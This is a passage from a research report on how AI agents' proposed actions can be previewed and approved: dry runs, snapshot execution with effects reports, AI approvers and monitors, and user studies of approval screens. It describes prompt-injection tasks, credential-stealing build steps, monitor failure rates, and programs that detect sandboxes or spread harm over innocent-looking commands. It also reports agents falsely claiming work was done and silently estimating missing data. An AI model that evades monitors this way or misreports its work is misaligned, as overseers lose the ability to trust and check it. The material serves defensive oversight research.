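The easiest consequences to describe are immediate changes of state, such as new file contents, deleted database rows and lower bank balances. Among the 207 reports in which Zhong and colleagues found harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting and 39% involved deletion. The harm reached outside the project folder in 42%, so a description that covers only the project would often miss it.

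Comparing files before and after an action doesn't show whether data has left the machine, and the victim may not notice either. In the reports that made clear whether users noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately, but 8% never did, typically because an attacker had silently copied their credentials.

A change that seems minor at first can have larger effects later. For example, a file added to Git's hooks folder may run at every commit from then on. One participant in the workshops had accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app and didn't notice until it had affected their progress.

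Each of the other effects may be reversible only for a limited time or only in part. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of a message that the sender can retract for only two minutes and an order that is easy to cancel until the shop ships it. Undoing an action can also leave traces, such as a confirmation email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies agents' actions by reversibility and borrows the idea of compensation from database theory. In compensation, a second action makes up for the first without erasing it. A refund, for instance, returns the money but leaves both the charge and the refund on the statement.

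People often disagree about reversibility. When pairs of trained annotators labelled recorded phone actions for Zhang and colleagues, they agreed on the overall level of impact 95.0% of the time but on the type of reversibility only 55.5% of the time. The label "Reversible" is therefore less useful than "You can restore this from the bin for 30 days". Mistakes about reversibility can cause lasting harm. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the victim had recovered, 40% of the harm was permanent and another 29% took substantial effort to repair, although people may be more likely to post about disasters than about small accidents, which would inflate these figures.

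A cumulative effect depends on earlier actions as well as the proposed one. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a limit on how much value can leave a cryptocurrency wallet in 24 hours, counting both the pending transaction and previous ones. Such a running total is useful only if the person knows what it measures. If someone swaps $10 of one token for ether and then swaps the ether for another token, the total is $20. They still have about $10 worth of tokens, so a preview that called this "$20 spent" would be misleading.

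Finally, an effect can violate the user's instructions, as when the auditor who should get only totals receives the raw invoice rows. Someone has to compare the effect with the request to identify a violation, which is close to making the decision itself.

### Where a consequence ends and a verdict begins

People who disagree about whether to approve an action should still be able to agree that a description of its consequences is true. This is one way to tell a consequence, such as "Deletes `src/`, which contains 41 files", from a verdict, such as "Performs a dangerous deletion".

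Context belongs in the description when it passes this test. Resetting a database can be routine in development and catastrophic in production, as Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SABER*, a benchmark for the safety of coding agents. Anyone can check that the live shop uses this database, and a description that left this out would be useless. Words such as "stale", "unneeded" and "clean up" fail the test, because an agent that uses them is assuming that nobody wants the files.

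An agent can describe a command's effects correctly and still misjudge them, so it matters to keep the description separate from the verdict. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged the project, and showed the agent a summary of file changes after each command. In eight tasks it recognised the damage and restored the files. In the other three it saw the damage and accepted it. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but treated it as normal for a deployment. A person who received only that verdict wouldn't have known about the deletion.

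Software can't avoid judgment entirely, because choosing which four of 3,000 changed files to show first requires deciding what matters. A reasonable compromise is to show the effect next to the user's own words and let the user compare them, as Hossain and colleagues' interface does.

### Reading the command without running it

Software can describe a command's consequences by static reading, which means analysing the command and any files it refers to without running anything. A program might parse `rm -r build/`, look up what `rm` does, and list the contents of `build/`. This is fast and can't cause damage.

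Describing a command's consequences works well for common programs with simple arguments. With other commands, the software may fail at the first step, which is parsing. *CARE* (2026), which describes a checker for agents' shell commands, reports that its parser couldn't read 11% of a sample of 65 dangerous commands. The software can at least detect this kind of failure and request help. A more serious error occurs when the software parses the command correctly but has no information about what the invoked program does. Mathematicians proved in the 1950s that no procedure can work this out for every program, and compiled programs are hard to analyse in practice.

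When a static reader can't interpret a command, it has to either let the command through or interrupt the user, even if the command is harmless. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) tested a prototype that took the more cautious approach. It could not clear 87.0% of 28,798 ordinary commands, mostly because they ran programs that weren't on its list of trusted tools.

### Asking a model to predict

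An AI model can read unfamiliar code and fluently describe what the code will do. These predictions can be very accurate for small, self-contained changes. In *Neural Change Prediction* (2026), a specially trained version of GPT-4.1 predicted with 95% accuracy how a single code change would alter a program's output.

Predicting what happens on a whole machine is harder. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models what a terminal would display after a command. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.8 out of 100 when it had only the session so far, and 65.4 when it could also consult notes compiled from earlier sessions and keep track of changes. Another model assigned the scores, judging accuracy, consistency and format. The scores don't directly measure knowledge of a command's effects, because some commands, such as those that delete files, usually display nothing.

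The same researchers tested what happens when errors accumulate. They had an agent play a text game about household chores, with a model generating the game's responses. The agent completed 97% of its tasks in this simulated game, but when the researchers replayed its moves in the real game, only 3% of the tasks succeeded. In one case, the agent tried to put down an object with a command that the game doesn't support. The model responded that the object had been put down, and its later responses were all consistent with that mistake.

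A prediction's coherence is therefore poor evidence that it is correct, and a reader can't easily tell whether it is. Newer models probably predict better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model that sees only the command `./tool` can do little more than guess what it does from the name.

### Rehearsing the action

Instead of analysing a command, software can use a dry run, which many programs offer, to report what the command would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends dry runs, drafts and staged execution wherever a task permits them.

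A dry run is only as reliable as the code written for it. `make -n` prints the commands in a Makefile instead of running them, which would reveal that a "clean" target deletes `src/`. If the Makefile calls a script, however, `make -n` prints only the script's name. It also still runs any line marked with a plus sign, so a malicious Makefile could cause damage during the dry run.

Infrastructure plans are a more elaborate dry run. Terraform is a tool that sets up servers and databases from a written configuration. Its `plan` command compares the configuration with what exists and lists what it would create, change or destroy. This can reveal a consequence that a diff hides. Some settings can't be changed on an existing database, so a one-line edit may appear in the plan as destroying the old database and creating an empty one. The plan doesn't describe the data in the old database, so the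 reader has to know whether anyone still needs it.

Some cryptocurrency wallets simulate a transaction before carrying it out. According to MetaMask's *What are transaction simulations?*, the wallet shows the owner the estimated changes to their balance before they confirm. "You will send 2 ether and receive nothing" would warn most people off a scam. But a preview of balances would show no change if the owner gave a stranger permission to take tokens later, because giving permission doesn't move any tokens.

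Simulations can fail silently. Fireblocks' *Transaction Simulation*, the documentation for a wallet used by businesses, lists the operations it can estimate. If a transaction contains any other operation, the wallet shows no estimate, but the user can still approve the transaction. A line reading "Effects unknown" would be safer than a blank space.

Transaction previews can also be wrong. Persson (2024), in *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*, warns that the outcome may differ from the preview because the blockchain's state has changed, the outcome depends on randomness, or a contract behaves differently in a simulation. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* adds that wallets usually rely on an outside provider for the blockchain's current state, so false data from the provider produces a false preview. Thieves have also exploited the delay between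 preview and execution. SC Media's *Transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets* reports that a fake website showed its victim a small expected gain, changed the contract's state after the simulation, and took about $460,000.

### Running the command in a snapshot

The most direct method is to take a snapshot of the files, run the real command, and observe what it does. If the person or program reviewing the command rejects the result, the software can restore the files from the snapshot.

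YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, lets an agent run commands without prompts and holds back all of its changes until the user reviews them together at the end and accepts them. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS stops the agent and asks the user at that moment. For example, a malicious component might try to read the user's key for logging in to servers while an agent compiles a program. An ordinary prompt would have shown the command `cargo build`, whereas YoloFS asks "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?"

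Asking about effects can also mean asking less often. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed a response from the user 0.9 times per task on average, and 0.4 times with YoloFS. A program gave all the responses, so the tests show how many questions arose, not how well people would answer them.

Caper, which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, makes a decision after every command instead of at the end of the session, and it does so without asking a person. In one of their recorded cases, an agent runs `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script whose name suggests a harmless check of the project's dependencies.

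1. **Snapshot.** The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Caper saves the container's state, which takes about a third of a second.
2. **Traced execution.** The command runs once with the network disabled. Caper records the system calls, which are the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or a connection. It withholds the command's output from the agent.
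3. **Effects report.** Caper compares the files before and after, and extracts the important events from the trace. In this case, the script had read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords and keys, and tried to connect to three outside addresses. The report also links each output or connection to files that the same process had read beforehand.
4. **Decision.** An AI model reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a short reason. Here it blocked the command because a dependency check has no need to read credentials and contact outside servers.
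5. **Commit or rollback.** If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changed files and gives the agent the output. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try something safer.

The trace for this script was 165 KB, and the report was 3.4 KB. On SABER's tasks, the median trace was 62.5 KB and the median report was 0.9 KB, about two short paragraphs. Caper shortens the trace by removing routine events, such as the loading of standard libraries, and grouping repeated ones. If a report is still too long, Caper first merges files by directory and then replaces them with counts. It also states how many events it left out.

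The trial runs added about half a second to each allowed command and a second and a half to each blocked one.

### What the effects report was worth

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. One of them, SABER, has 716 tasks in realistic project folders, and they used the 682 that need only a shell. Some tasks contain hidden instructions from an attacker, some offer the agent a risky shortcut, and some contain a warning, such as a README note, that the user's request would be harmful in that folder. Whether a run counts as harmful depends on the commands the agent ran or the state in which it left the folder, so an agent can't pass just by sounding careful.

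The test with paired tasks mentioned earlier is YoloFS-Ext, which they built from the hidden-damage tasks of Zhong and colleagues. It has 102 dangerous tasks, in which a project tool also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each has a safe twin that runs the same command with a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a mistake.

The table shows results for Caper and four of the six existing systems in the comparison. TS-Guard is a model trained to score the risk of tool calls.

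| Approval system | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Harmful command blocked, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – | – |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

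Across the six existing systems, the rate of harmful outcomes ranged from 14.8% to 21.2% on SABER and from 35.3% to 94.1% on YoloFS-Ext. TS-Guard, CARE and auto mode blocked harmful commands as often as the safe commands paired with them, so their d′, which measures how well a system tells the two apart, was zero on these pairs. Caper's was about 3.3. TS-Guard blocked 39% of all commands on YoloFS-Ext but rarely blocked the ones that did the damage.

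The fairest comparison is probably in Claude Code, where Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper and changed nothing else. On SABER, the rate of harmful outcomes fell by about a third, from 14.8% to 10.0%. On YoloFS-Ext, it fell much further, to 6.9% from 62.7%. Both approvers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the difference came from the information the model was given and how it was presented. This also means the test doesn't measure auto mode with Anthropic's own model.

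The 1.0% figure for safe twins is probably too optimistic for ordinary work. The safe tools leave every existing file's content intact, so a report of a lost source file is almost enough to identify an unsafe tool. Real commands often delete and overwrite files for good reasons. On SABER, where the decisions are less clear-cut, Caper blocked 23.7% of commands. The agent completed 48.6% of tasks safely with Caper, compared with 57.4% without any approval. Some of those blocks were surely right, but some presumably stopped useful work.

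### Predicted and observed effects

Wu and colleagues also tested whether Caper needed to run the command. In one version, the approver read only the conversation, including the proposed command. In another, it also received a prediction of the effects, which the same model wrote after reading the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep. In the full version, the approver received the observed effects instead of a prediction.

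| What the approver read | Harmful outcomes | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions reduced harm at least as well as observation did. The gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks and could easily be chance. But with predictions, the approver still blocked most of the harmless commands. It blocked every safe twin that was a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read, and 46% of the safe scripts, which the model could read in full. Wu and colleagues think that predictions leave the approver uncertain, and that it tends to refuse when uncertain.

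A person who is warned about most of an agent's harmless commands will probably learn to ignore the warnings.

Harmful outcomes rose from 7.8% to 13.7% when the report left out the diffs of changed text files. The increase came entirely from tasks in which the tool overwrote a file. In one example, the diff let the approver see that a comment reading "removed" had replaced the code, while the report without it showed only that the file had shrunk from 29 bytes to 11.

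All these results come from an AI approver. They show that a capable reader can use the effects report to tell harmful commands from harmless ones, but not that people would read or understand it. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model as the approver, the report cut its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report seems to have made that model more willing to approve commands without helping it notice damage. A hurried person might respond the same way.

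People would also need different wording. In another recorded case, a database migration dropped three tables. The report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model correctly inferred that data had been lost. Many people would miss this and approve the migration. "Deletes three tables" would be much clearer, but software has to be able to interpret databases to write it.

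### Effects outside the sandbox

A snapshot can restore only what it contains, so restoring local files doesn't undo an email the agent has sent, an invoice it has paid or rows it has deleted from a remote database. On SABER, YoloFS left slightly more harm than no approval. Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials that the agent sent before anyone could undo the command.

Caper avoids this problem by cutting off the network, but then the rehearsal may not show what the command would really do. For example, a program that downloads instructions and follows them will fail. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the program's traffic to a recording proxy, a substitute server that logs each request and returns a placeholder. That would show what the program tried to send, but not what it would have done with a real reply.

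For many actions outside the sandbox, the best available way to preview the consequences is with a draft or a copy. An agent can write an email without sending it, or try a migration on last night's backup. The backup may lack today's orders, so the description should include the backup's date.

A program can also be malicious. It might detect that it is running in a sandbox and do nothing unusual there, or spread a harmful change over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark included such programs.

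### Changes between description and execution

Dry runs and wallet simulations predict what an action will do, but the situation may change before the action runs. If a colleague adds a file to `build/` after the dry run, the real command deletes that file too, even though it wasn't on the list. This becomes more likely the longer the person takes to decide. Terraform reduces the risk by letting users save a plan and refusing to apply it if Terraform's own records have changed since.

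Caper avoids a second run by keeping the execution that the approver judges, so for local files the description can't go out of date in the seconds before a model decides. A human approver could take much longer. If the user edited one of the same files in the meantime, the software would have to merge the two versions or run the command again and produce a new description.

### Long lists of effects

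An accurate description can still fail if it is too long. Installing one package may create thousands of files, and a reader looking through a list of them could miss the line stating that the installer also edited the user's login script. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people reviewing a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with a large impact. People reviewing a list of effects could easily do the same.

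Grouping shortens the list but can hide the item that matters. For example, "Changed 2,314 files in your home folder" would hide a change to the login script. A better summary would always list some effects separately: deletions of files that existed before the session, changes outside the project, reads of secrets, attempts to send data, and anything that will run later. The package files could then share a single line.

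This ordering relies on general rules, which don't reflect what a particular user cares about. If an agent is supposed to resize 800 holiday photos, the important effect might be that it overwrites one of them.

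## Experiments that compare formats on the same decisions

A long list of effects can make the fact a reader needs hard to find, so it needs better organisation. A bare command such as `npm run analyze` omits that fact and needs more information.

An experiment can separate the effects of these two remedies only if some of its displays contain exactly the same facts, and few experiments meet that condition. In Qin and Duan's test of wallet screens, for example, the better screen added a summary, highlighting and a coloured risk label all at once.

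Two sets of studies from 2026 come closer. Hossain and colleagues compared four screens for approving pending actions, two of which showed the same facts. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the record that people use to check an agent's finished work.

### Four screens for one email

In the invoice case described earlier, the user says the auditor should get only summary totals, but the agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`, which contains raw invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues tested proposals like this one, and harmless ones, on four screens.

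| Screen | What it contains | What it shows in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | The agent wants to send a report to the auditor |
| Exact arguments | The description and the arguments of the call | The attachment is `report.csv`, and the recipient is the approved auditor |
| Chronological log | The arguments, the user's original instructions, and all recorded events in order | The user allowed only totals, and an earlier event selected raw rows |
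| Cumulative Consent Ledger | The same facts as the log, linked together | The raw rows went into the file that the agent wants to send |

Hossain and colleagues designed the ledger around four principles. The first is to restate the user's intent, so the screen shows the original restriction word for word. The second is to tie the review to the exact action, so the screen takes the tool, file and recipient from trusted records. The third is to state the consequence, so the reviewer reads in a short statement directly above the buttons that the "attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the email would send it to the auditor. The fourth is to keep every claim checkable, so the reviewer can open the events behind the statement, and the screen marks any gaps in the evidence.

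The statement doesn't describe the email as a violation, because that would have given ledger users a fact that log users lacked and invalidated the comparison.

Even so, the distinction between adding information and organising it is a little blurred here. The log records that the agent selected raw rows, wrote a file, and now proposes to send that file. A patient reader could work out from these events everything the ledger shows, but the ledger gives new information to a reader who would never have connected them.

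The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 for each screen. After two practice trials, each person judged 12 proposals, six harmful and six harmless, for a total of 960 decisions. The proposals involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Some came at the end of workflows of up to 12 steps.

| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | d′ | c |
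|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | +0.75 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | +0.56 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | +0.35 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | +0.19 |

The approval rates are from the paper. The values of d′ (discrimination) and c (approval bias) were calculated for this report by applying the formulas given earlier to the paper's pooled counts.

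The information added between the conventional prompt and the log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Reorganising the log's information cut them by a further 8.3 points. Legitimate approvals fell by only 5.8 points from the top of the table to the bottom.

### Better judgment or more caution

People with the fuller screens were better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones, and they were also less inclined to approve. Their added caution seems to have mattered more. If people with the conventional prompt had kept their d′ of 1.26 but been as cautious as the ledger users, their approval rate would have fallen from 55% to about 33% for harmful proposals, and to about 79% for harmless ones. If they had instead gained the ledger users' d′ without becoming more cautious, they would have approved about 45% of harmful proposals and 95% of harmless ones.

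The change in caution is also better established than the change in d′. If all the decisions were independent, the fall in c from the conventional prompt to the ledger would be about four standard errors. The rise in d′ would be slightly less than two, which is borderline evidence. Decisions by the same person aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger for both.

Pooling the decisions makes these values even less exact. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one is very lenient (c = +1) and the other very strict (c = −1). The lenient reviewer refuses 50% of harmful proposals and 2% of harmless ones, while the strict reviewer refuses 98% of harmful proposals and 50% of harmless ones. Averaging their refusal rates gives a d′ of only about 1.3. A screen that made people's thresholds more alike could therefore raise the pooled d′ without improving anybody's judgment. Calculating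 d′ separately for each participant would avoid this problem, but with six harmful proposals per person, the individual estimates would be very noisy.

Greater caution was appropriate in this experiment because half of the requests were harmful. If harmful requests were rarer, the same caution would lead people to refuse more harmless requests for each harmful one they stopped. If 10 out of 1,000 requests were harmful and people refused each kind at the same rates as in the experiment, ledger users would stop seven or eight harmful requests and refuse about 140 harmless ones. Users of the conventional prompt would stop four or five and refuse about 80. People would presumably become more lenient if they almost never saw a harmful request, but the experiment can't show how much more lenient, or whether the ledger would keep its advantage.

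### The ledger against the log

Only the comparison between ledger and log isolates the effect of organisation, and its result is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may therefore prevent a large share of unsafe approvals, or it may have no effect. They estimated that it reduced legitimate approvals by 1.7 points, with an interval from a reduction of 10.9 points to an increase of 7.5.

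| Screen | Comprehension questions correct | Median decision time | Workload score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 0.210 |
| Exact arguments | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 0.187 |
| Chronological log | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 0.164 |
| Ledger | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 0.143 |

People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the interval for this difference (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) just excludes zero. Comprehension was also higher with the ledger, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Workload was about the same.

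Both screens, however, were slower and more demanding than the conventional prompt. A person who handled 100 requests a day at the median times would spend about 55 minutes on them with the ledger and 27 with the conventional prompt. The volunteers read two practice cases and 12 real ones in a session of about 20 minutes, so it is unknown whether anyone would still read the ledger carefully after a month.

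Ledger users' higher accuracy probably explains most of their improvement in Brier score, a measure of the error in people's stated confidence. Hossain and colleagues interpret the improvement as better calibration. Ledger users made 80.8% of their decisions correctly and log users 77.5%. If everyone had stated their group's accuracy as their confidence every time, the groups' Brier scores would have been 0.155 and 0.174, a gap of 0.019. The actual gap was 0.021, so there is little sign that ledger users knew better which of their decisions were right.

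Unsafe approvals fell by almost the same amount with the ledger for both types of harm, which is also puzzling. The ledger is meant to connect a proposal with earlier events, so it should help most with cumulative violations, which depend on those events. For these, unsafe approvals fell from 29 out of 80 with the log to 22 out of 80 with the ledger, or about 9 percentage points. For local violations, which a reviewer can recognise from the call itself, they fell from 10 out of 40 to 7 out of 40, or about 8 points. With so few cases, chance could have hidden a real difference between the two reductions. But the results fit general caution, or a more prominent reminder of the user's restriction, at least as well as they fit better understanding of the history.

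When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 out of 30 harmful proposals with each screen. For example, an agent might copy salaries into a spreadsheet, chart them, and put the chart in a slide deck for a client. A single statement that the deck draws on salary data doesn't explain how, and the reader may not believe it or see why it matters. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram of the chain or a step-by-step derivation for such cases, but they didn't test either.

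The participants also saw only correct statements. A working product would need a monitor to produce them, and Hossain and colleagues tested theirs separately, without people. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as lacking enough evidence to decide. It also flagged five of 120 harmless cases. With complete records, it flagged 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 51 when the researchers withheld some of the records.

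Those results raise the question of why a person should decide at all when the monitor can. When Hossain and colleagues let the monitor block actions automatically, successful attacks against one agent fell from 52 out of 120 to six, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. Scripted cases and a clearly stated policy helped the monitor. People may be more useful where it reports missing evidence, and Hossain and colleagues propose sending those cases to a reviewer and stating what evidence is missing.

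### Checking a finished task

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people who return to a task after an agent has finished and must judge whether its answer is right. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent works in a web browser and leaves a trace of text, summaries and screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

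In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work with the ordinary trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Many participants found the trace too long and repetitive to read closely.

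The trace could be wrong as well as long. One participant, who was ordering a pizza and side dishes, read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Rearranging the agent's text couldn't have corrected the mistake, because the text was false.

The second study tried three shorter displays, with the full trace still available beside them:

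- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation design described the answer and the steps behind it in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had apparently met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family wouldn't bring guests.

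| Design | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification looks best, but the percentages for wrong answers come from only 23 judgments per design, of which 9, 12 and 15 were correct. Each design was also tested on different tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. People using it spent longer and opened the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design), which may have helped them as much as the lists did.

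When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart encourages this error because it shows the plan better than the execution. For the aquarium question, a sensible plan is to find the daily prices, multiply by four, find the price of the passes and subtract. The boxes and arrows would look just as sensible if the agent had made up the youth price instead of finding it.

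Assumptions also differ from steps because the trace may never state them. It may not mention, for example, that the agent assumed there would be no guests, so listing assumptions means interpreting the trace as well as organising it. Participants liked these lists, and some used them to find errors.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the trace. When a participant selected a requirement, the interface scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. Symbols showed whether the agent had met each requirement, contradicted it or left it unresolved. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

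Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the ordinary trace to 77.1% with the new interface, or from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48. The effect was g = 0.18, where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. According to the published averages, people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain came from right answers, of which people rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

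People did find errors faster. When they correctly judged an answer to be wrong, they took 230 seconds on average instead of 271 (g = −0.65), although the interval for this effect includes zero.

More worryingly, when people missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface than with the ordinary trace, averaging 4.82 rather than 3.64 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88). With the ordinary trace, people were much more confident when they accepted right answers (5.05) than wrong ones (3.64). With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both (4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones), so low confidence was no longer a sign that an accepted answer might be wrong. The averages for wrong answers come from only 11 missed errors per display, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

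Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. They prepared the annotations by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met in the trace still got a tick, and a wrong answer could appear beside a row of ticks. The ledger has no ticks, and its statements come from recorded events, which may be why it shows no similar harm. But nobody has tested how ledger users react to a false statement, and Hossain and colleagues call such a test a necessary next step.

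It is also unclear how much of this applies to approving actions. The participants judged finished answers to factual questions and could use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves. Someone approving a payment has no result to inspect and can't try the payment first to see what happens. They also have to decide whether they want the action, rather than whether an answer is correct.

### Other comparisons from 2026

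Several later experiments found that people like a reorganised record, but few measured whether it helps them find mistakes. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 researchers to review long research projects that an agent had carried out. One interface had a chat transcript and a document viewer. The other added a tree of what the agent had pursued, postponed and ruled out, along with maps and tables of its results. The transcript contained the rejected options, but participants often didn't see them there. With the second interface, the median rating for understanding the agent's decisions rose from 3.8 to 6.0 out of 7, and workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 out of 20.

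These are people's impressions of their own understanding, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results give some reason to distrust such impressions. Suh and colleagues planted no bad decisions for participants to catch. Some participants found both interfaces equally useful for harder questions, such as whether two findings contradicted each other.

Diagrams don't always make the work feel easier, either. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers modified a program with a coding agent. Half had only a chat, and half also had a live graph of the program's parts that marked what the agent had changed. The two groups scored about the same on the main test of how well they understood the program, but the graph users reported higher mental demand and less trust in the agent. Lower trust could be a good sign if it made them check its work more, but the study was too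 small to settle that.

Studies that collected only opinions provide even weaker evidence. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts gave a graph of an agent's steps an average of 4.43 for interpretability and gave raw logs 2.51 for usability, so the two scores can't be compared directly. In *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 12 developers used a visual map of how each of an agent's edits changed the structure of their own programs. After a week, they reported that the map helped them see whether edits had stayed within scope. No group worked without the map, so the study can't show how many out-of-scope edits the developers would have caught anyway.

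In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) varied the text beside a code diff. They showed 34 people the same nine changes, each with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject it. Some changes came with the recommendation alone, some also with review comments, and some with comments and detailed explanations attached to particular pieces of code. People trusted the AI most when they had the detailed explanations (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for the recommendation alone), but they followed its recommendation most often, 89.2% of the time, when they had comments without the detailed explanations.

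Gao and colleagues suggest that the longest explanations may have led people to question the AI more. That is possible, but the study measured agreement with the AI, which is good only when the AI is right. A mistake in the random assignment also gave the three versions an uneven mix of changes.

The setup around a request can matter as much as its format. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. A third group left the decisions to an AI model.

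People who had set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action, even though the descriptions of the actions were the same. The rules themselves let little through, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Yan compared whole systems, so we can't tell from the experiment why these people approved more. But the difference is nearly as large as the gap between the conventional prompt and the full log in Hossain and colleagues' study.

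### The experiment nobody has run

No published study seems to have compared raw commands, diffs, descriptions of consequences and agents' explanations by showing people the same proposals in each format. Hossain and colleagues did not test shell commands or code diffs, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not test pending actions. In both studies, at least about half of the cases were bad, whereas a developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before seeing a harmful one.

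Such an experiment would have to be large. Researchers would need about 450 independent decisions on harmful proposals for each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between the log and the ledger (32.5% and 24.2%). Hossain and colleagues had 120. If each participant saw one harmful proposal among 100, the experiment would need about 450 people per format, or 1,800 for four formats. Anthropic's test of manual approval was more than half that size, with 1,053 testers who each saw one planted command, but all of them saw the same format.

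## Natural-language explanations: describing an action and justifying it

An experiment comparing explanations with other formats would first have to define "explanation". Products use the word for at least four kinds of text, and a reader has to check each kind against something different. The table gives one sentence of each kind for `make clean && make`.

| Kind of text | Example | What a reader can check it against |
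|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Runs the Makefile's `clean` target and, if that succeeds, its default target." | The command, with some knowledge of `make` |
| Statement of effects | "Deletes `build/` and compiles the program again." | The Makefile and the project folder, or a trial run |
| Purpose | "This will give you the fresh build you asked for." | The user's request |
| Argument for approval | "You can safely approve this, because it deletes only files that the compiler can recreate." | The files it would delete, although "safely" is a judgement |

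In the destructive workspace described earlier, where "clean" deletes the source code, the paraphrase would still be true, but the statement of effects and the argument would be false. The purpose would correctly repeat what the user wanted, but the command wouldn't achieve it, because no source code would be left to compile. Someone who confirms that the paraphrase matches the command has therefore learned nothing about the other three sentences.

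Products often mix these kinds of explanation. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reproduces the definition of a shell tool with a field called "description". The model must use this field to state its purpose ("Why I am running this bash command"), although the name suggests a paraphrase of the command.

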